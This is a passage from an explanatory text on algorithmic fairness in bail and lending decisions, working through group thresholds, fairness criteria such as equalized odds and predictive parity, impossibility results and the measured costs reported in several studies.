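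Canay and colleagues object that disparate impact alone does not show what a court should change, since it can come from a judge's preferences, her prediction errors or accurate statistical discrimination. Separating these causes again requires a model in which a judge's threshold depends only on race. The estimate of overall disparate impact does not need that model, but it assumes that the trend continues up to a release rate of 100% and that the recorded misconduct is what judges are supposed to prevent.

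Arnold, Dobbie and Hull also simulated a remedy that does not require knowing the cause of a judge's disparate impact. A court would give each judge separate release quotas for white and Black defendants, set to remove that judge's estimated disparate impact. Applying the quotas only to the judges with the largest estimates reduced the average disparate impact by 36%, and applying them to all judges nearly eliminated it.

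## Checking which fairness criteria a threshold rule can satisfy

A court that gives a judge separate release quotas for two groups in effect gives her two risk thresholds, because she would fill each quota with the lowest-risk people in that group. Group thresholds can satisfy some fairness criteria but not others, and which ones they can satisfy often depends on the groups' risk distributions.

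Suppose judges know everyone's true risk. In group A, low risks are more common than high ones. The density at risk r is 2(1 − r), which falls in a straight line from 2 at no risk to 0 at certainty. In group B, every risk between 0 and 1 is equally common. The base rate is 1/3 in group A and 1/2 in group B. If a judge detains everyone with a risk of at least t, she produces these rates:

| | Group A | Group B | A when t = 0.5 | B when t = 0.5 |
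|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share detained | (1 − t)² | 1 − t | 25% | 50% |
| False positive rate | (1 − t)³ | (1 − t)² | 12.5% | 25% |
| True positive rate | (1 − t)²(1 + 2t) | 1 − t² | 50% | 75% |
| Share of the detained who would reoffend | (1 + 2t)/3 | (1 + t)/2 | 67% | 75% |
| Share of the released who would reoffend | t(3 − 2t)/(6 − 3t) | t/2 | 22% | 25% |

To get group A's false positive rate, for example, we multiply the density by 1 − r, the chance that someone with risk r would not reoffend, and integrate over risks above the threshold t. This gives (2/3)(1 − t)³. We then divide by 2/3, the share of the group who would not reoffend, to get (1 − t)³.

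### Criteria that equalize one rate

With a common threshold of 50%, all five rates differ between the groups, so the judge violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. She also violates all four with any other common threshold, unless she detains everyone or no one.

The same thing happens with real defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues looked for the single threshold that would detain the riskiest 30% of defendants in Broward County. That threshold would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

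A common threshold can produce different detention and false positive rates even when groups have equal base rates. Suppose group C's risks are spread evenly between 25% and 75%, so that its average is 50%, like group B's. A judge who applies a 70% threshold to everyone would detain 30% of group B but only 10% of group C, with false positive rates of 9% and 5.5%. A common threshold reliably equalizes these rates only if the groups have the same risk distribution, though they could also match by coincidence.

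With group thresholds, a judge can equalize any one of the first three rates. As she raises a group's threshold from 0 to 1, each rate falls smoothly from 100% to zero, so she can hit any target in either group. Suppose she keeps group B's threshold at 50% and adjusts group A's to match:

| What the judge equalizes | Threshold for A | Share of A detained | False positive rate in A | True positive rate in A |
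|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Share detained (demographic parity) | 29% | 50% | 35% | 79% |
| False positive rate (equal opportunity) | 37% | 40% | 25% | 69% |
| True positive rate | 33% | 45% | 31% | 75% |

Group B's rates stay at 50%, 25% and 75%, so each adjustment equalizes one rate between the groups and leaves the other two unequal. She could also have raised group B's threshold or moved both thresholds. The best pair of thresholds depends on how much harm a detention does.

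All three adjustments make the judge stricter with group A, the safer group. To satisfy demographic parity, for instance, she has to jail people in group A at 29% risk while releasing people in group B at 49%.

Conditional statistical parity requires more thresholds. Suppose the number of prior convictions is the only legitimate factor. Suppose also that the two groups have the same risk distribution among defendants without convictions, and the distributions from the example among those with convictions. If the judge uses a 50% threshold for everyone in group B, she needs thresholds of 50% for members of group A without convictions and 29% for those with convictions. She would then jail a man in group A with a 40% risk only if he had a prior conviction. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore let the threshold depend on both the group and the legitimate factors.

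These results assume that risk varies continuously. If 20% of a group shares a score of seven, moving the cut-off from eight to seven raises the group's detention rate by 20 points, and the judge may be unable to match the other group's rate. She can match it by drawing lots to decide which people with a score of seven to detain. This randomization is limited, since she still detains everyone with a higher score and releases everyone with a lower one.

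### Equalized odds and the ROC curve

Equalized odds requires a judge to match both the false positive rate and the true positive rate across groups, but she can set only one threshold per group. The standard tool for studying this problem is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the judge detains nobody, and ends at (1, 1), where she detains everyone. A higher curve means she can catch more would-be reoffenders at the same rate of wrongful detention.

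Each group has its own ROC curve, and each threshold puts the judge at one point on it. Hardt and colleagues show that fixed thresholds can satisfy equalized odds only at a point where the groups' curves meet. The thresholds at that point need not be equal. Their result concerns loans, where the labels are reversed, but it also applies to bail because equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups.

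In the example, the curves meet only at their endpoints. To show this, suppose both groups have the same false positive rate, and let x be its sixth root to avoid fractional powers.

1. In group A, (1 − t)³ = x⁶, so 1 − t = x². The true positive rate is x⁴(3 − 2x²).
2. In group B, (1 − t)² = x⁶, so 1 − t = x³. The true positive rate is x³(2 − x³).
3. Subtracting A's rate from B's gives x³(x³ − 3x + 2) = x³(1 − x)²(x + 2).

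The gap is positive whenever x is between 0 and 1, so group B's curve is above group A's everywhere except at the ends. For example, at a false positive rate of 12.5%, a judge detains 50% of the would-be reoffenders in group A and 58% of those in group B. The only pairs of thresholds that satisfy equalized odds are those that detain everyone or no one.

She can satisfy it by deliberately making worse decisions about group B. With a threshold of 60% for group B, the false positive rate is 16% and the true positive rate is 64%. If she then sends home 7 out of every 32 members of group B above 60%, chosen at random, both rates fall by the same proportion, to 12.5% and 50%. These are group A's rates at a threshold of 50%.

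Hardt and colleagues describe the general method as a random mixture of two thresholds. The decision maker is lenient with everyone below the lower threshold, strict with everyone above the upper one, and decides at random for the people in between. In the lottery just described, no one's risk reaches the upper threshold, so chance decides for everyone above 60%. The judge could instead detain all members of group B with a risk of at least 73% and a random 5.5% of the rest. This would produce the same two rates and therefore the same utility, but the randomness would jail some very safe people instead of releasing some dangerous ones.

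A judge could also match group A's rates without a lottery, by detaining members of group B with risks between about 64% and 96% and releasing the rest of the group. But this rule frees the most dangerous people in the group. To match group A's rates, she has to detain some members of group B while releasing others with higher risk, and a lottery at least gives people with the same risk the same chance of detention.

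Equal opportunity avoids these problems because it compares only one of the two rates. But Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in the stricter criterion, equalized odds. Under it, a decision maker can do no better in any group than in the one whose outcomes are hardest to predict, so she has a reason to improve predictions for that group. This incentive is useful only if better predictions are possible. If the risks in the example already reflect everything a judge could learn, the lottery in group B helps nobody in group A.

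Fixed thresholds do sometimes work. In the earlier frisk example, 10% of a group was armed, and a cut-off of 2 for the signal of suspicion meant a risk threshold of 45%. Suppose 20% of a second group is armed, but the signals of armed and unarmed people follow the same bell curves as in the first. The same cut-off then satisfies equalized odds, although it corresponds to a risk threshold of 65% in the second group, where a given signal means a higher risk. Hardt and colleagues call ROC curves like these "matching" because the curves coincide, even though each point on them corresponds to a different risk threshold in each group.

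Valera and colleagues are too optimistic about fixed thresholds. They list avoiding "disparate mistreatment" (unequal error rates) among the goals for which the best rule is a fixed threshold per group. In general, this holds only for equalizing one error rate at a time. Equalizing both is the same as equalized odds, and the example shows that fixed thresholds may not be enough for that.

### Predictive parity

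Predictive parity also imposes two conditions, one on the detained and one on the released. With a threshold a for group A and b for group B, the conditions are

(1 + 2a)/3 = (1 + b)/2 and a(3 − 2a)/(6 − 3a) = b/2.

The first equation gives b = (4a − 1)/3. Substituting this into the second and simplifying gives 3a = 2, so the only solution is a = 2/3 and b = 5/9. With these thresholds, in each group, 78% of the detained and 28% of the released would reoffend.

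This time the judge has to be more lenient with the safer group. She detains 11% of group A and 44% of group B, so the detention gap grows from 25 points under the common threshold to 33. The gap in false positive rates grows too, from 12.5 points to 16 (4% for group A and 20% for group B).

The detention gap follows from simple accounting. Let π be a group's base rate, m the share detained, v the share of the detained who would reoffend and w the share of the released who would. Everyone is either detained or released, so π = mv + (1 − m)w, and therefore

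m = (π − w)/(v − w).

Predictive parity makes v and w the same in both groups, so the gap in detention rates equals the gap in base rates divided by v − w. Since v − w cannot exceed 1, the detention gap is at least as large as the base-rate gap. In the example, the base rates differ by 1/6 and v − w is 1/2, so the detention gap is 1/3.

Some authors require only that the share of the detained who would reoffend be the same in each group. A judge who sets a separate threshold for each group can meet this weaker criterion much more easily. If she detains everyone in a group, the share equals the group's base rate, and it rises as she raises the threshold. She can therefore equalize the shares at any value above both base rates, provided each group has people at every level of risk. With a threshold of 50% for group B, she would need 62.5% for group A.

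In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) prove a version of this for scores with finitely many values. They note as a drawback that, in their lending example, the criterion leads to a lower bar for the group that is already more creditworthy. They find the same pattern with COMPAS scores, where equalizing the share of reoffenders among people rated high-risk leads to a more permissive rule for white defendants.

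The weaker criterion can also lead a decision maker to reject the applicants it ranks highest. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) simulates a bank whose borrowers from two groups must repay at the same rate. One group is small and contains many reliable applicants. To match a high repayment rate in that group, the bank would have to reject many profitable applicants from the large group. It earns more by lending to everyone in the small group except the applicants most likely to repay.

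Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, give a condition that rules out such results. To check it for bail, a court applies the best common threshold and calculates the share of detainees in each group who would reoffend. If the smallest share is at least as high as every group's base rate, the best rule under the weaker criterion uses ordinary group thresholds. In the example, with a common threshold of 50%, the smallest share is 67% and the highest base rate is 50%, so the condition holds. When the condition fails, Zeng and colleagues recommend considering a different fairness criterion.

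Full predictive parity is harder to satisfy, and for some groups no pair of thresholds works. It requires the gap in average risk between detained and released people to be the same in both groups. Groups B and C have the same base rate, but wherever the judge sets the thresholds, the gap is 50 points in group B and 25 points in group C, where risks only range from 25% to 75%. She could still satisfy predictive parity by using a threshold of 50% for both groups but deciding a random half of group B's cases by coin toss. In both groups, 62.5% of the detained and 37.5% of the released would then reoffend.

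Even when a pair of thresholds satisfies the criterion, another rule may satisfy it with higher utility. For example, the judge could detain everyone in group A with a risk of at least 62.5%, and a randomly chosen 31 out of every 32 members of group B with a risk of at least 50%. In both groups, 75% of the detained and 26.5% of the released would then reoffend. If detention is half as harmful as a crime and the groups are the same size, this rule has a slightly higher utility than the thresholds of 2/3 and 5/9.

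Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule under predictive parity treats people out of order of risk in every group but one, unless fixed thresholds happen to satisfy both conditions. In group B, someone with a 90% risk may go free while someone with a 55% risk goes to jail.

### Scores with only a few values

The calculations so far use smooth distributions, but COMPAS has only ten scores. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, work out which fairness criteria can be satisfied when scores take finitely many values. They assume that the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual rates of reoffending in each group.

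Suppose a tool gives scores of 20%, 40% and 60%. In one group, 50% of people get the lowest score, 30% the middle one and 20% the highest. In the other group, these shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. A judge who neither detains everyone nor releases everyone has two possible thresholds for each group:

| | Detained who would reoffend, safer group | Detained who would reoffend, riskier group | Released who would reoffend, safer group | Released who would reoffend, riskier group |
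|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain at 40% or above | 48% | 52.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Detain at 60% only | 60% | 60% | 27.5% | 32% |

Each row satisfies only one half of predictive parity, and using a different row for each group satisfies neither. If there were only two scores, a common threshold would satisfy both halves, because everyone detained would have one score and everyone released the other. With three scores, the people on one side of the threshold don't all have the same score, and the mix of scores differs between the groups.

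The judge can make the two groups match in the second row by drawing lots among people in the safer group with a score of 60%. If she detains only 5 out of every 14 of them, but everyone with that score in the riskier group, the share of released people in the safer group who would reoffend rises to 32%, the same as in the riskier group. But she then detains 7% of the safer group and 50% of the riskier one, and releases most of the safer group's highest-risk members.

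Benger and Ligett describe the general case with a map for each group, with the share of reoffenders among the detained on one axis and the share among the released on the other.

1. Fix the share of the group that the judge detains. A threshold, with a lottery at the cut-off if necessary, makes the detained as risky as possible and the released as safe as possible. This is a point on the outer edge of the group's map.
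2. A pure lottery that detains the same share of people puts both values at the group's base rate.
3. By using the threshold in some cases and the lottery in the rest, the judge can reach every point on the straight line between these two.
4. Predictive parity holds if both groups are at the same point, so the judge can choose only from the area where their maps overlap. The best choice is on the edge of this overlap.

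A point on the edge of the overlap is usually on the outer edge of only one group's map, so no threshold reaches it in the other group, even with a lottery at the cut-off. Thresholds without a lottery are rarer still, since they correspond to only a few corner points. With ten scores, each group has nine of these points, which makes 81 pairs, and a pair has to satisfy two equations exactly. Sometimes the best rule uses no such threshold in either group. The maps may also not overlap at all, which becomes more likely with more groups.

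In the COMPAS data, the most accurate rule that Benger and Ligett found under predictive parity selects every black defendant with a score of at least 5. No threshold gives matching rates for white defendants, and the closest one is 6. Benger and Ligett ignored race when estimating what each score means, so the example assumes that COMPAS is perfectly calibrated between the groups. With credit scores, the best rule also used something other than a threshold for white applicants. It was 86.8% accurate, compared with 88.2% for the best rule without a fairness criterion.

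### Criteria that exclude one another

A judge who can satisfy each of two criteria separately may still be unable to satisfy them together. Chouldechova shows this with an equation that holds for any decision rule, whether or not it uses thresholds. With v again for the share of the detained who would reoffend,

false positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate.

The equation comes from counting the people detained. For every person rightly detained, (1 − v)/v people are wrongly detained. The other factors turn these counts into rates by adjusting for how many people in the group would and would not reoffend. If two groups have the same v and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the rule detains no would-be reoffenders or never detains anyone wrongly.

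In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the factor π/(1 − π) is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If a tool with predictive parity flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, it would have to wrongly flag black defendants who did not reoffend at about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute could therefore be right about the numbers, and a different cut-off could not have achieved both predictive parity and equal error rates.

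Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They consider three conditions. Scores must be calibrated in each group, meaning they match the actual rates of reoffending. The average score must be the same in both groups among people who would reoffend, and also among people who would not. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

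A short calculation shows why. Let h be the average score of people who would reoffend and k the average score of the others. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

πh + (1 − π)k = π, which means k = (1 − h)π/(1 − π).

If two groups have different base rates but the same h and k, this can hold only when h = 1 and k = 0, which means the scores are perfect. Even the true risks violate the conditions in groups A and B. People who would reoffend have an average risk of 50% in group A and 67% in group B, and people who would not have an average risk of 25% in group A and 33% in group B.

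Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also prove that scores can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. They note that the result applies to human decision makers as well as algorithms.

As a partial solution, Canetti and colleagues propose leaving some cases undecided and passing them to someone else. In the example, a court could set aside a quarter of each group so that the remaining people in groups A and B have identical risk distributions. Any common threshold would then satisfy every criterion for the remaining people. But the people set aside would all have risks below 50% in group A and above 50% in group B, so whoever decides their cases would face a much larger difference between the groups than the court started with. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility results still apply to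 the process as a whole.

The table covers groups with different risk distributions and excludes rules that detain everyone or no one. A lottery "at the cut-off" applies only to people whose score equals the threshold.

| Criterion | Common threshold | Group thresholds | Randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Only by coincidence | Yes | At the cut-off, if many people share a score |
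| Conditional statistical parity | Only by coincidence | Yes, if they also vary with the legitimate factors | At the cut-off, if many people share a score |
| Equal opportunity (equal false positive rates) | Only by coincidence | Yes | At the cut-off, if many people share a score |
| Equalized odds | Only by coincidence | Only where the ROC curves meet | Usually needed in at least one group |
| Predictive parity, detained only | Only by coincidence, or if the judge detains only people with the top score | Yes, at values above both base rates that each group can reach | At the cut-off, if many people share a score |
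| Predictive parity, detained and released | Only by coincidence, or if there are only two scores | Only for particular pairs, which may not exist | Often needed, and often part of the best rule |
| Calibration | Depends on the score, not the threshold | Depends on the score, not the threshold | Not needed |

### The same rule as bias and as fairness

Valera and colleagues describe the best rule under a criterion such as demographic parity in the same form as a biased judge's rule, with one threshold per group. The only difference is that policymakers derive the best rule's thresholds from the criterion, while the judge's thresholds reflect the judge's own leanings.

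A judge might detain members of group A when their risk is at least 37% and members of group B when it is at least 50%. She may dislike group A, or she may have calculated these thresholds to equalize the false positive rates. Her decisions are the same either way. She is biased against group A by the definition that follows Becker, because she detains its members at a lower risk, but she is fair by the standard of equal opportunity, because she detains 25% of the people in each group who would not reoffend.

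With thresholds of 2/3 for group A and 5/9 for group B, the judge would satisfy predictive parity but would be biased against group B by Becker's definition. With a 50% threshold for everyone, she would be unbiased by that definition but would fail all the criteria for decisions. Whether she counts as fair depends on whether a court ought to equalize thresholds or rates, which can't be determined from the records.

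Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that economists who study police and judges want to know their thresholds, but have to infer them from detention rates and hit rates, which can mislead because of infra-marginality. They find it ironic that the usual fairness criteria for algorithms compare the same kind of misleading averages, even though an algorithm's designers can see its thresholds directly.

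Most biased judges do not happen to satisfy any of the criteria. As a judge lowers group A's threshold from 50%, the gap in false positive rates narrows until it disappears at 37%. Below that, group A has the higher rate. At 20%, she detains 51% of the people in group A who would not reoffend, compared with 25% in group B.

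## Finding the best thresholds under each criterion and who bears the cost

Many pairs of group thresholds satisfy the same criterion, and some lose much more utility than others. In the previous section's example, low risks are more common than high ones in group A, and every risk is equally common in group B. A judge who keeps group B's threshold at 50% can achieve demographic parity by lowering group A's to 29%. If a detention does half as much harm as a crime (c = 0.5) and the groups are the same size, she loses 16% of the utility she would get from a 50% threshold for everyone. The best pair of thresholds that achieves demographic parity loses only 9%.

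### Why the best rules use group thresholds

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule under either demographic parity or equal false positive rates sets one threshold per group, though the thresholds differ between the two criteria. Under conditional statistical parity, the best rule sets a threshold for each combination of group and legitimate factors. The theorem assumes that risk varies continuously between 0 and 1.

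Demographic parity requires the judge to detain the same share of each group, say 30%. If she detains someone outside the riskiest 30% of a group, she can release that person and detain a riskier member of the same group instead. This prevents more crime without changing the detention rates, so the best rule detains the riskiest people in each group.

For equal false positive rates, a one-for-one swap does not work because it changes the false positive rate. Suppose a rule jails 100 people with a risk of 20% and releases 200 people from the same group with a risk of 60%. The judge can improve on it as follows:

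1. She releases the 100 people at 20%. Of these, 80 would not have reoffended, so she wrongly jails 80 fewer people.
2. She jails people at 60% until she is wrongly jailing as many as before. Only 40 of every 100 would not have reoffended, so she can jail all 200.
3. The false positive rate is now the same as at the start, but she detains 100 more people in total, and 100 more of the people she detains would have reoffended.

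She prevents 100 more crimes and detains 100 more people, so utility rises by 100(1 − c). She can make such an exchange under any rule that jails some people while releasing riskier ones from the same group, which is every rule except a threshold rule.

The judge still has to choose how strict to be. Suppose she satisfies demographic parity and considers detaining the same small additional share of each group. The additional people would come from both groups in proportion to their size, and their risks would equal their groups' thresholds. Detaining them raises utility if their average risk is above c and lowers it if their average risk is below c. At the best pair of thresholds, the average threshold, weighted by group size, is therefore c.

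A court can also fix the share of defendants it detains, rather than fixing c, and look for the rule that prevents the most crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that this gives the same set of rules, because each value of c corresponds to one detention rate.

Thresholds can satisfy a criterion without being the best ones that do. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point to an earlier method for conditional statistical parity. It grouped defendants with similar records into bands and equalized detention rates within each band, but left the total share detained in each band unchanged. These thresholds are not optimal, because the best rule may detain more people in one band and fewer in another.

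### How a multiplier shifts the thresholds

Later work expresses the best thresholds with a single number, λ, which sets the penalty on the gap between the groups' rates. The judge maximizes utility minus λ times the gap. Suppose group B has the higher rate. Detaining a member of group B widens the gap, so she does it only if the gain, p − c, exceeds the added penalty. She accepts a small loss to detain a member of group A, because doing so narrows the gap.

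*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for demographic parity and equal true positive rates, and *FairRR* (2024) also covers equal false positive rates. Both assume the decision maker wants to minimize errors, which corresponds to c = 0.5, but the same reasoning works for any c. Let N(g) be the share of all defendants who are in group g, N₁(g) the share who are in g and would reoffend, and N₀(g) the share who are in g and would not.

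| Criterion | Threshold for B | Threshold for A |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | c + λ/N(B) | c − λ/N(A) |
| Equal true positive rates | c / (1 − λ/N₁(B)) | c / (1 + λ/N₁(A)) |
| Equal false positive rates | 1 − (1 − c) / (1 + λ/N₀(B)) | 1 − (1 − c) / (1 − λ/N₀(A)) |

With λ = 0, both groups have the threshold c. Raising λ moves the thresholds apart and narrows the gap, so a computer can find the right value by trying one, checking whether the gap is still too large, and adjusting. Sharma and colleagues show that this requires only risk estimates and group labels.

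*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves that group thresholds are best for a family of criteria in which each detention adds an amount to the gap that depends on the person's group and changes linearly with their risk. Equalized odds and predictive parity often need lotteries as well (see the previous section).

The formula for demographic parity implies that the smaller group's threshold moves further. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) explains that small shifts preserve more accuracy, so it is better to give the smaller shift to the group with more people. If group B made up only 10% of defendants in the example, the best thresholds would be 47.5% for group A and 72.4% for group B, so demographic parity would mostly mean leniency toward the riskier minority. If group A made up 10%, the best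 thresholds would be 30.8% for group A and 52.1% for group B, which would mostly mean severity toward the safer minority.

### The two-group example

With groups of equal size and c = 0.5, the best thresholds for demographic parity average 0.5, so t_B = 1 − t_A. Equal detention rates require (1 − t_A)² = 1 − t_B. Combining the two gives

(1 − t_A)² = t_A, so t_A = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382 and t_B ≈ 0.618.

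The formulas in the table give the thresholds for the other criteria, with λ at about 0.04 for both:

| Criterion | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Share of A detained | Share of B detained | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Equal false positive rates (equal opportunity) | 43.0% | 57.0% | 32% | 43% | 3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 40.2% | 59.6% | 36% | 40% | 6% |
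| Demographic parity | 38.2% | 61.8% | 38% | 38% | 9% |

Each changed decision lowers utility by the distance between the person's risk and c, so the first small shifts in the thresholds lower it by almost nothing, and later ones lower it more. If the judge halved the gap in detention rates, from 25 percentage points to 12.5, she would lose 2.3% of utility, about a quarter of the loss from closing the gap completely. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that threshold rules are still best when a criterion only has to hold approximately.

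The losses in utility look small because gains and losses for different people partly cancel out. With 1,000 defendants in each group, replacing the common threshold changes these decisions:

| Criterion | Newly jailed in A | Of these, would not reoffend | Newly released in B | Of these, would reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 74 | 40 | 70 | 37 |
| Equal true positive rates | 107 | 59 | 96 | 53 |
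| Demographic parity | 132 | 74 | 118 | 66 |

Under demographic parity, the judge jails another 13% of group A, all with risks between 38% and 50%. She releases another 12% of group B, with risks between 50% and 62%. The people released benefit, including 52 who would not have reoffended. The people newly jailed in group A are harmed, and so are the victims of the 66 who reoffend.

Jailing more people from group A also prevents 58 crimes, so the total number of crimes rises by only 8 and the number of people in jail rises by 14. But the crimes affect different people. If offenders mostly harm members of their own group, crime would rise in group B, which has fewer people in jail, and fall in group A, which has more.

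### Measured costs in bail

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of imposing each fairness criterion, using data on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. For each criterion, they looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, and compared them with a single threshold for everyone that also detains 30%.

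| Criterion | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk | Low-risk detainees per 1,000 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% | 51 |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% | 42 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 4% | 10% | 30 |

"Low risk" means that the common threshold would have released the person. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk person detained takes the place of someone with a higher risk. The common threshold would detain a much larger share of black defendants than white defendants, so the fairness criteria mostly lead to jailing more white defendants and releasing more black ones.

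The 9% increase in crime is not comparable with the 9% loss in the two-group example, because that loss also counts the harm of detention. Two years is much longer than most people wait for trial, so the percentages are better for comparing the criteria than for forecasting how much crime would occur.

The figure for conditional statistical parity depends on which factors count as legitimate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used only the number of prior convictions, grouped into four bands.

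The estimates also rely on arrest data. If the police are more likely to arrest black people than white people who commit the same crime, the data understate the risk of white defendants. Jailing more of them would then prevent more crime than the study assumes, so meeting the fairness criteria would increase crime by less than it estimates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider this less of a problem for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested resembles the mix that victims report.

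### Measured costs in lending

Hardt and colleagues calculated the cost to a lender, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003. The labels are reversed here, so Y = 1 means that a person repays and d = 1 means that they get a loan. The lender makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of repaying. The researchers compared Asian, white, Hispanic and black applicants under five rules:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
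|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 100% |
| Race-blind | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The maximum-profit rule sets each group's cut-off at the score where 82% of that group's members repay, so the score cut-offs differ between groups but the risk threshold is the same. The race-blind rule uses one score cut-off for everyone and earns slightly less, because the same score corresponds to somewhat different risks in different groups.

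Equal opportunity costs the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity because it allows approval rates to differ when repayment rates do. Equalized odds costs more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender can no longer benefit from its more accurate predictions for white applicants.

These percentages illustrate the differences between the criteria but do not predict what a real lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues counted someone as defaulting if they failed to pay on any account, partly because this measure makes the criteria easier to tell apart. An 18% default rate on any account corresponds to a rate of about 2% on new loans.

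Benger and Ligett measured how much accuracy was lost by requiring predictive parity. For the credit scores mentioned in the previous section, the loss was 1.4 percentage points. In a separate test, they predicted whether people in California earned more than a certain amount, and compared men with women. Accuracy fell from 81.90% to 81.67%, although the rule satisfied predictive parity only approximately on new data.

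Requiring predictive parity lowers accuracy only slightly for credit scores, but it has a large effect on black applicants. Without this requirement, 91% of approved white applicants would repay, compared with 79% of approved black applicants. The rule with predictive parity raises the repayment rate among approved black applicants to 91% by approving fewer of them. The share of rejected black applicants who would have repaid rises from 13% to 23%.

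Given these figures, the accounting identity from the previous section implies that the approval rate for black applicants falls by roughly 15 percentage points. The rate for white applicants changes much less. Most of the harm therefore falls on black applicants who would have repaid their loans.

### Who pays for poor predictions

Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria move the burden of poor prediction from applicants to the decision maker. Suppose a lender that doesn't follow these criteria has 1,000 applicants from a small group, of whom 700 would repay, but its data do not show which ones. It estimates that each applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, below the 82% it needs, so it rejects all of them. The 700 who would have repaid are denied loans, and the lender has little reason to collect better data on a small group.

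Now suppose the lender has to satisfy equal opportunity and approves 80% of reliable applicants in other groups. To match this rate, it has to approve 800 people from the small group at random, of whom 560 repay and 240 default. If a repaid loan earns 18 units and a default costs 82, the lender loses 9,600 units. With data that identified the 560 reliable applicants, it would earn 10,080 units instead, so it has a strong reason to improve its predictions.

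Equalized odds gives an even stronger incentive, but applicants still bear some of the burden. In the credit study, equalized odds made lending more cautious and made it slightly harder for reliable applicants in every group to get loans.

The argument works less well for bail, because the judge doesn't bear the consequences of her mistakes as a lender does. Suppose 30% of a group would reoffend, the judge can't tell which members, and she jails only people whose risk of reoffending exceeds 50%. Without a fairness criterion, she releases everyone. If the false positive rate in another group is 20%, equal opportunity requires her to jail 20% of this group at random. Of every 1,000 members, she jails 200, of whom 140 would not have reoffended.

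She could instead match the rates by releasing nearly everyone in the other group, but this would harm the victims of the additional crimes. Either way, the people harmed cannot improve the predictions. The court pays for the jail cells and may face criticism, but because of selective labels, it may not notice how much its poor predictions harm the people it jails.

Equal opportunity can therefore have opposite effects on a group whose outcomes are hard to predict. It helped the group in the lending example, where the lender rejected its members by default, and harmed the group in the bail example, where the judge released its members by default. If 60% of the group would reoffend, the judge would otherwise jail the whole group, but the criterion would require her to release 80% of its members. The harm would then fall on potential victims.

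Better predictions reduce the loss from requiring equal opportunity or equalized odds, since a perfect prediction satisfies both. They cannot eliminate the loss from requiring demographic parity when base rates differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also suggest making mistakes less harmful, for example by placing risky defendants under community supervision instead of jailing them.

### Why some studies find almost no cost

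Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, came to a much more optimistic conclusion. They studied four programs that had too few resources to help everyone:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The researchers compared racial groups.
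- San Jose, California, had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect for serious safety violations. They compared richer and poorer neighborhoods.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to prevent students from dropping out. They looked for the 10,000 students at highest risk in the state of San Salvador, and compared students who were old for their grade with the others.
- DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, was a hypothetical case, in which they imagined helping 1,000 projects that might not get funded. They compared schools by poverty level.

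Here d = 1 means getting help, so equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the same share of people in need gets help in each group. Without adjustment, the models' rates differed widely between groups. In Johnson County, for example, the rate was about 50% higher for white people than for other people. The researchers used past data to set a threshold for each group that equalized the rates, kept the total number of places the same, and tested the thresholds on later data.

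The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities. Precision, the share of places that went to people who needed them, changed by at most one percentage point in each of the four programs, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

The results differ from those of the bail and credit studies partly because of the choice of measure. In the two-group example, requiring equal true positive rates reduces utility by 6% but accuracy only from 75% to 74%. Demographic parity reduces utility by 9% and accuracy to 73.5%. Accuracy falls so little because it includes the many easy decisions that no criterion changes. A one-point drop in accuracy can therefore be a substantial loss, and the studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

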